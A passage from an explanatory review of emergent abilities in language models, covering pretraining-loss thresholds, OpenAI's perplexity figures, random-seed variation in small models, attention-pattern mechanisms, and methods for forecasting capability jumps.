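### Is the bend a discontinuity?

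In mathematics, a curve is discontinuous if its value jumps. A curve with a sharp corner is still continuous, because only its slope changes suddenly. The formula for an emergent ability allows both, since the score jumps at the threshold if f starts well above 0 and only turns a corner if f starts at 0. Du and colleagues describe scores on all four tests as climbing gradually once loss falls below 2.2, so their evidence supports a corner at most.

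Even a corner is hard to tell from a smooth bend. The first curve below is an invented one with a true corner at 2.2. The second bends smoothly and has no special point at all:

| Loss | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a corner | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy with a smooth bend | 25.1% | 25.3% | 26.0% | 27.8% | 30.1% |

The curves are never more than about one percentage point apart. Even on a test as long as MMLU, chance alone often moves a score by 0.4 points, and neighbouring snapshots of a model can differ for other reasons. A tester would need many snapshots with losses very close to 2.2, preferably from several training runs, to tell the two curves apart. Changing the horizontal axis from loss to size or compute wouldn't help, because a smooth change of scale can't create or remove a corner.

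Du and colleagues write that continuous metrics can't eliminate the "tipping point." Their data support this if "tipping point" means a clear change in how quickly the scores improve, but not if it means a sudden change in the model. The flat stretch still matters for forecasting, because accuracy in the snapshots with a loss above 2.2 showed no sign of the later rise.

### OpenAI's published losses

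In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly connected loss to ability for much more capable models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods used to build AI systems use intelligence that comes from pretraining, so developers should track how well their base models predict text. He reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, and proposes it as a shared measure for safety standards.

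overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later OpenAI models. A model at about 0.76, which the summary doesn't name, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. These levels correspond to typical next-token probabilities of 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% at 0.76 and about 50% between 0.68 and 0.70.

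These losses are much lower than Du and colleagues' 2.2 partly because OpenAI measured them on different text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tested 13 base models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Code is often repetitive and easier to predict than ordinary prose. The 2.2 threshold therefore has no known equivalent for losses on OpenAI's data.

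The link between 0.76 and mathematics was made only after OpenAI had trained a model, measured its loss and found out what it could do. A test like Du and colleagues' would need to give the same problems to several models on each side of the proposed level, ideally including models of different sizes that reach it by different routes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. The forecast of "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 was made in advance, but it names no task or score that could prove it wrong. Du and colleagues warn that larger scales may not bring new tipping points.

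The mathematical results are not in doubt. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a construction of non-sofic groups, which both settle long-standing problems. The model also wrote a computer-checkable version of each proof. But OpenAI gives no loss for this model, so its results can't be placed at 0.76 or any other level. The model also had further training after pretraining, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that contributed to its success.

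There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a piece of code add up to 900 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 tokens and the model predicts the code equally well, the average rises to about 0.95. Without a correction, this would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was.

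The philosopher Toby Ord raised another concern, that newer models train on more code, so they could improve on OpenAI's data without improving as much on other text. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds that it still matches perceived performance surprisingly well.

### The faster fall since early 2026

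Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by date, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

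The multiple is uncertain because only a few of the 13 models came after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, and METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

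gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. That could explain the sharp break in the trend without research having suddenly become seven times as productive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The explanation is plausible and fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. If it is right, the rate of progress since February overstates the pace OpenAI can sustain.

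If ability simply followed loss, it should also have started improving faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports no such change in either METR's own capability index or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. Each index combines the results of many tests into one number.

In 2024, the best ECI scores started to rise about twice as fast around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI's models drove the change, as nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time, whereas it later improved faster without a matching speedup in the index. Base models trained on one body of text may lie on a single curve, but OpenAI's finished models evidently don't.

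### More ability at the same loss

The clearest examples come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. But a base model's loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses:

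| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3 the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

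This is a serious problem for a definition of emergence that uses loss alone. If o3 can do something that GPT-4.5 can't, the ability is present at the higher loss and absent at the lower one. Du and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only base models, and they acknowledge that further training on instructions can improve performance on tasks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Their definition should therefore apply only to models with the same training after pretraining.

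Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of the base model behind each. The text was newer than anything the models had trained on, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in tokenizers. A linear formula then predicted each model's ECI score:

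ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c was 6.9 points a year, so a model released a year after another with the same base loss would be expected to score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose about 52% as fast as ability overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

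Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a mixture of other data. This weakens Ord's objection to measuring loss on code, at least for open models. But the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the estimate can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other improvements. The formula also assumes linear relationships, and an index that averages many tests would smooth out a threshold on any one of them. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

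The claim that abilities appear at a loss threshold matters most for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits to loss and don't cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov estimates that freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. According to oaoage, Kaplan also worries that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loss can mislead: a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but its abilities could otherwise be arbitrarily high.

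Three METR researchers suggest another reason why ability can differ from what loss predicts. In a note that Techkoll summarises, they propose that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use several output tokens. Log-perplexity measures only single-token prediction, while the capability indices let models write at length before answering. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but the year-parity experiment is a small example of ability changing while loss stays the same. Writing the year first made PaLM 2 Large far more accurate without changing its parameters or, therefore, its pretraining loss.

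## Identical models trained from different random seeds

Two models with the same design, the same training data and almost the same pretraining loss can still differ in whether they can do a task. The difference comes from the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and often the order of the training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained up to 250 copies of a model, changing only the seed. On several tasks the copies split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't, and larger models usually learned it more often. Most published scaling curves have only one training run per model size, so some of the jumps in them may depend on the seed.

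### Hundreds of copies of small models

The main task was adding long numbers. The models wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, and the prompt marked which digits belonged together. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers exactly, which requires a procedure that still works beyond the training lengths. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies at each size. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 in one set of models and the layer width in another. If the models had the usual proportions, the largest had about 40 million parameters.

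In a second task, the model had to count from one number to another. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The experiment used 250 copies at each model size.

None of the smallest addition models could add 40-digit numbers. At three layers, some runs jumped to high scores while others still failed. With more layers, the most common score jumped at one size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both grew gradually.

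These tasks seem to have a real minimum model size. No single-layer counting model could count through 60 numbers, however wide it was, although all were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. With two layers, about three quarters of the runs succeeded. For addition, the minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so plotting one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

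### How gradual odds produce a sudden curve

In this invented example, a run scores 90% if it learns the task and 0% if it doesn't. Only the share of successful runs changes with model size.

| Parameters (millions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that learn the task | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 0% | 4.5% | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% | 85.5% |
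| One run per size, laboratory A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One run per size, laboratory B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges at 16 million parameters, while Laboratory B would see it appear, vanish and return as model size increases. With these odds, a laboratory that trains one model per size has a 56% chance of getting a single clean jump, which could come at almost any size. Averaging over many runs removes the jump, but every run scores either 0% or 90%, so the average doesn't describe any actual model.

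Using the same seed number at every size doesn't control for random variation, because a seed produces unrelated initial parameters in models of different sizes. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose almost in a straight line with size for one seed number and jumped for another.

Variation between random seeds can also make a curve fall. As four-layer counting models got wider, their average score dropped before rising again because a smaller share of runs succeeded at first. The average among successful runs kept improving. Some of the U-shaped curves in the inverse scaling contest could have a similar cause, although distractor tasks explain at least Negation QA well.

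PaLM 2's flat results on year parity come from only three model sizes, presumably with one training run each. If each run had a 30% chance of learning to answer directly, all three would fail about a third of the time. GPT-4 also scored close to 50%, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

### Two groups under a continuous score

Exact match could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score. For each sum, they found the token of the correct answer on which the model had the highest loss, and then averaged these worst losses over all the test sums:

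error = average over answers of max(−ln p),

where p is the probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. If even the worst token has a probability above one half, the model will get the whole sum right under greedy decoding. Unlike exact match, the score changes gradually as that probability rises. The runs still formed two groups.

This weakens the argument that emergence comes from the metric, but the score is still harsh. It ignores every token except the worst, so a model that has learned 39 digits out of 40 can score as badly as one that has learned none. The researchers chose it because errors were rare, and averaging over all tokens would have hidden them.

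An experiment on MMLU, an exam with four answer choices per question, avoids this problem because each answer is a single token. Training 80 large models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reset the weights in its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

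When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored roughly at chance or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (p < 0.001). In the loss on the training text, the runs formed only one group.

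However, the two groups differed mainly in answer format. Picking letters at random scores 25%, so a model scoring near 0% wasn't giving valid letters. The experiment shows that learning to answer in the right form can depend on the random seed, which matters for any benchmark, but it provides little evidence about reasoning. The comparison of sizes is also imperfect. With 10% exam questions, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or better, but that model made five passes through the training data while the smaller one made two.

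### When the other group has learned something else

A model that fails a test may still have learned something. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb gives the right question. All the training questions were ambiguous in this way. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary verb produces correct English.

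Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra layers made the models more consistent, but a few consistently applied the wrong rule. A developer who trained one model of each size could have seen accuracy rise from 70% to 100% or fall to 0%.

### Ten runs of each Pythia model

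The models in these experiments were trained on narrow tasks or partly rebuilt. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues) looks for the same randomness in ordinary pretraining. It uses ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Most of these runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine new seeds to the original run at each size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, with a snapshot saved every 1,000 steps for most of that time. The seeds changed both the initial parameters and how documents were shuffled together, so a difference between runs could come from either.

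Baherwani and colleagues counted a run as successful if its final snapshot gave the correct next token the highest probability. They then looked for the first snapshot that did so. On a prompt that counts from 1 to 9 and starts again, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. The successful runs learned the pattern abruptly but at widely varying points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

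They saw similar patterns on three other prompts, where the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate were 74%, all ten runs would still succeed 5% of the time. Success also depends on the exact prompt. At 410 million parameters, only seven of the ten runs solved every version of the copying task that the researchers tried, and a single run could learn different versions at different times.

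### Copying attention patterns into an earlier snapshot

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful snapshot of a run with the one before it to find out what had changed inside the models. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens.

They gave the same prompt to both snapshots and recorded the patterns in the later one. Then they ran the earlier snapshot again, with one head forced to use its later pattern and everything else unchanged, and measured how far the probability of the correct token rose. After testing each head this way, they replaced the patterns of the 16 that helped most, all at once. This restored most of the ability. Replacing fewer heads restored less, because the heads had complementary functions. On the counting prompt, for example, one attended to the previous token and another located the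 token to copy.

This is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, since changing only the patterns changed the answer. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which favours a good result. Also, finding the right tokens is most of the solution to a copying task, so changing the patterns might restore much less on a task that then requires calculation with those tokens. Still, the heads were not specific to a single prompt. For pairs of copying prompts, the two sets of 16 heads overlapped on average nearly five times as much as expected by chance.

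### Why attention patterns can arrive suddenly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains the delay mathematically. Its simplified model reads T tokens, only one of which matters. The model has to learn where that token is and what to do with it, and each part is hard to learn without the other. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the useful token gets only 1/T of it and the rest goes to noise. As the model slowly learns to use the token, it begins to benefit from attending to it, and more attention makes the token easier to use. The two improvements then reinforce each other and the loss drops quickly.

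In this model, the length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to

T × √d / B,

where d is the number of values that represent each token and B is the number of times the useful token appears. Doubling the length of the text doubles the wait, and repeating the useful token shortens it. In small transformers, the wait grew more slowly with length, by a factor of about 1.7 for each doubling, but the improvement was still abrupt.

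To test whether finding the right attention pattern was the main obstacle, Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks where the correct pattern was known. In one task, each output bit records whether a fixed set of eight of the 16 input bits contains an odd number of 1s. The models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits, training succeeded in under 1,000 steps.

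More heads generally helped, and the researchers suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently. If so, success would be random but more likely in larger models. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern during training, the chance that at least one of H heads finds it would be 1 − 0.95^H, which is 34% with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. This chance rises smoothly, although each run either finds the pattern or doesn't. Extra layers didn't have the same benefit. On a version of the task with three relevant bits, one-layer models succeeded reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed.

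Attention patterns sometimes form gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment in which many heads developed this way and their combined effect produced a sudden change in behaviour.

### Many sudden steps in a smooth loss

If models learn individual skills suddenly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given skill or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th skill needed in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned n skills, its loss is approximately

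loss = floor + constant × n^−α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, which gives the familiar scaling law. The table shows an invented case with α = 1, where the loss is 1 on predictions that need a skill the model lacks and 0 on all others.

| Skills learned | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
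| Loss where the 30th skill is needed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average loss roughly halves with each doubling, while the loss on text that needs the 30th skill drops from 1 to 0 in one step. That drop barely changes the average because only 0.07% of predictions need the skill.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with small networks and 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. The overall loss followed a power law, although the networks learned each task suddenly. When Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters were tested on real text, the loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting most tokens requires many skills.

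That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of many small steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a truly smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sudden drops could have been noise.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden steps during training. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on 5,000 individual answer digits. When they grouped digits with similar loss curves, the groups matched positions in the answer, such as the thousands digit, but did not separate sums that needed a carry from those that didn't.

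One digit can depend on several skills, so they then split the loss into parts. A training step changes all the parameters at once, but the change is a combination of movements in separate directions, as a diagonal walk combines walking north and walking east. They estimated how much each direction contributed to the fall in loss on each digit, then grouped the digits again using these estimates. In one of the new groups, 97% of the digits needed a carry, compared with at most 51% in any group based on the whole loss. The model had evidently learned something specific about carrying that was not visible in its ordinary loss curves.

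It is less certain how sudden these hidden changes were. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of their groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had flattened. But their formula places a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The figure is therefore better evidence that learning happened late than that it happened abruptly. Their largest model, trained on Wikipedia, had 40 million parameters.

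Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide evidence at a much larger scale, from over 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell over a limited period and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and recorded when the main drop occurred. Many tokens had their main drop early and progressively fewer had it later, and the distribution of these times was enough to reconstruct the smooth overall loss curve. The S-shape was a convenient way to locate the main drop, so the good fit doesn't rule out slower improvement before or after it.

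### How much depends on luck

In the examples that Wang and colleagues compared across three seeds, the loss on a given token fell at similar times in each run. This seems to conflict with the Pythia results, where the times varied. One possible reason is size. Wang and colleagues followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models also learned more reliably in the Pythia experiments. Another possible reason is that training on ordinary text strongly constrains what a model learns about such text. The seed can affect the result more when a model has to add numbers longer than any in training, or apply a rule that the training sentences left ambiguous.

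The order in which models learn skills also seems fairly stable. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested snapshots of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. The models reached a fixed accuracy on each task at different times but in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. They usually learned tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals, after the separate skills. This fits the year-parity results, in which models could recall a year and recognise an even number before they could combine the two in a direct answer.

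Changing the random seed made little difference to the Pythia models' accuracy on broad benchmarks. van der Wal and colleagues found only two clear outliers among the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters and both with sudden spikes in training loss. But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same questions. Agreement between pairs of runs was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

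### From a jump in training to a jump across sizes

A jump during training happens within one model, whereas the emergent abilities in the 2022 catalogue are differences between finished models of different sizes. Jumps during training can produce these differences if larger models learn a skill sooner and all the models train for the same number of steps. Suppose a skill appears after 180,000 steps in a model with 20 million parameters and after 120,000 steps in one with 40 million. If training stops at 143,000 steps, only the larger model has the skill, so the skill seems to emerge at 40 million parameters. If training continued to 200,000 steps, both models would have it.

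But even if every model learns a skill suddenly, scores may not jump as model size increases. Scores on a test that draws on many skills will rise gradually if larger models have learned more of them. An average over many seeds will also rise gradually. Scores could also jump between sizes without any sudden learning, if small models have too few layers to carry out a procedure that larger ones learn slowly.

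Nobody has yet shown that the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM arose from differences between seeds. The Pythia experiments used models with at most 410 million parameters and prompts that need only a one-token reply, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results apply to larger models and harder abilities. Testing this directly would require training many large models from different seeds at each of several sizes around a reported jump, which would multiply the cost of an already expensive experiment.

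## Attempts to predict a jump before it happens

How sharply an ability rises with scale doesn't determine whether the rise can be predicted. Forecasters want to know whether tests on models that still fail a task can show when larger models will succeed. Researchers have found useful signs in the weaker models' rare successes and in how they respond to fine-tuning and hints. The best of these methods predicted a maths score to within three percentage points from models with a thousandth of the compute. However, most tests of these methods used large models that already existed, so they were easier than real forecasts.

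A formula with enough adjustable constants can fit a known jump. A better test is to fit the curve to the smaller models only and check its predictions against the results of the largest ones. Researchers who already know those results can still adjust the method until the predictions match, but registering a forecast before the results exist prevents this.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early registered forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It assumed that

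average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The forecast therefore covered the growth of an ability the smaller models already had in weak form, and it left out the problems where a new ability was most likely to appear. OpenAI also gives an example that extrapolation would have got wrong. On Hindsight Neglect, a task from the inverse scaling contest about whether a bet was worth taking, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

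### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The model samples an answer, a program checks it, and this repeats until the model has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. Easy problems need only a few samples, and harder ones get more, up to a limit of about 100,000.

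The estimate tends to be too high, because an early success raises it more than a late one lowers it. With a true success rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% for r = 1 and 0.2% for r = 2. When r is 1, rarer successes are overestimated by a larger factor, so the bias could distort the trend across model sizes as well as individual scores.

Hu and colleagues assumed, as in the 2023 argument about metrics, that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law. For a model with N parameters, this gives

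success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

which becomes a straight line on a graph of ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N. They trained two series of models on different data, fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. They did this once for each test as a whole, and once by fitting each problem separately and averaging the predictions. The second method also used the loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest problems.

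| Test | Actual | Whole-test forecast | Problem-by-problem forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper highlights the smallest of the four errors, 0.05% of the actual value on the first HumanEval result. The same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, where a model has to name a film from a row of emoji.

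These forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and about 2.6 times the training compute. That target model still failed more than 94% of the time on every test, so none of the forecasts covered a jump to useful accuracy. They do show that models can improve steadily while an ordinary test would show almost no improvement.

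Some improvements were gradual but still hard to forecast. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks with unusual patterns that a model has to pick up from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose smoothly but outpaced the formula by a growing margin, so extrapolating the formula from the smaller models would have underestimated the larger models' success.

Having several steps in a task can't explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easier steps improve quickly at first and the hardest step then limits the whole task, so progress slows relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task, and a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A formula with two such mechanisms matched the curves better, but had more constants to adjust. The researchers fitted it to results they already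 had and describe their check of the explanation as superficial.

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice questions or year parity, because random guesses soon succeed. When a question has two possible answers, random guessing takes only two attempts on average to get the right one.

### Fine-tuning to bring the jump closer

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a sign of a coming jump that would also work on multiple-choice tests. They found that when models were fine-tuned on a task, scores began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in less capable models, than when the models only saw a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in even weaker models. They could therefore measure this shift for several amounts of data and extrapolate back to estimate where the rise would begin with only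 the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

They described each curve as flat up to a corner and straight after it:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the flat score, A is the slope and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. With D fine-tuning examples,

E = k × (ln D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. Suppose the fit gives k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.7. The rise then begins at a loss of 2.58 with 6,400 examples and 2.30 with 400. Setting D to 5, for a prompt with five examples, gives a forecast of 1.86.

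Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had scored close to chance on all four tasks with ordinary prompts. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where scores actually began to rise. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how far ahead the method worked, they repeated the fit without the later snapshots. The last column compares the compute of the first model past the corner with that of the best model in the earliest successful fit.

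| Test | What it asks | Compute ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for Llama 2, Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would require growing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. The smaller OpenLLaMA models would need less growth for the same improvement, but a successful forecast could still be well off.

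The GSM8K result also depends on the earliest success, even though a fit with slightly better snapshots narrowly failed. Because the larger models already existed, Snell and colleagues could compare several formulas on the same four tasks. They preferred the one that generally worked best on those tasks, so it might be less accurate on a new one.

The Llama 2 forecast was closer to a real prediction. On APPS, a difficult programming test, the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems at the first attempt. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a Llama 2 model trained on the same kind of data but much larger than Meta's largest, which had 70 billion parameters.

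They don't know whether fine-tuning teaches the ability or draws out an existing one. The forecast doesn't depend on the answer, as long as the shift follows a regular pattern. Year parity would be a natural test, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that direct answers on month parity improved steadily with more practice questions.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. In this invented example, B is correct, and the probabilities are shares of everything the model might output next:

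| Model | A | B (correct) | C | D | B's share of the four options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 40% | B |
| Medium | 25% | 20% | 3% | 2% | 40% | A |
| Large | 30% | 60% | 4% | 2% | 62.5% | B |

The probability of the right answer rises fivefold from the small model to the medium one, yet the answer becomes wrong. On a test made up of such questions, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% and then return to 100%. A forecaster who predicted B's probability perfectly would still miss the fall without also predicting A's. Predicting B's share isn't enough either, since it is 40% in both the small and medium models. B's share guarantees a right answer only when it is above 50%.

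On ARC Challenge, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability a model gave the correct answer tracked compute much less closely once they compared it with the probabilities of the other options. The same held for most of the five model families and 12 benchmarks they tested, and scoring answers as only right or wrong weakened the link further.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Shifting probability between two unlikely wrong options doesn't change the answer, but shifting it to a wrong option that is nearly as likely as the correct one can, and these effects needn't cancel out across questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question separately. However, for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude, so it is unclear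 whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

### How often there is a trend to follow

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly along a simple curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much to follow, showed no clear trend, or fell as models improved.

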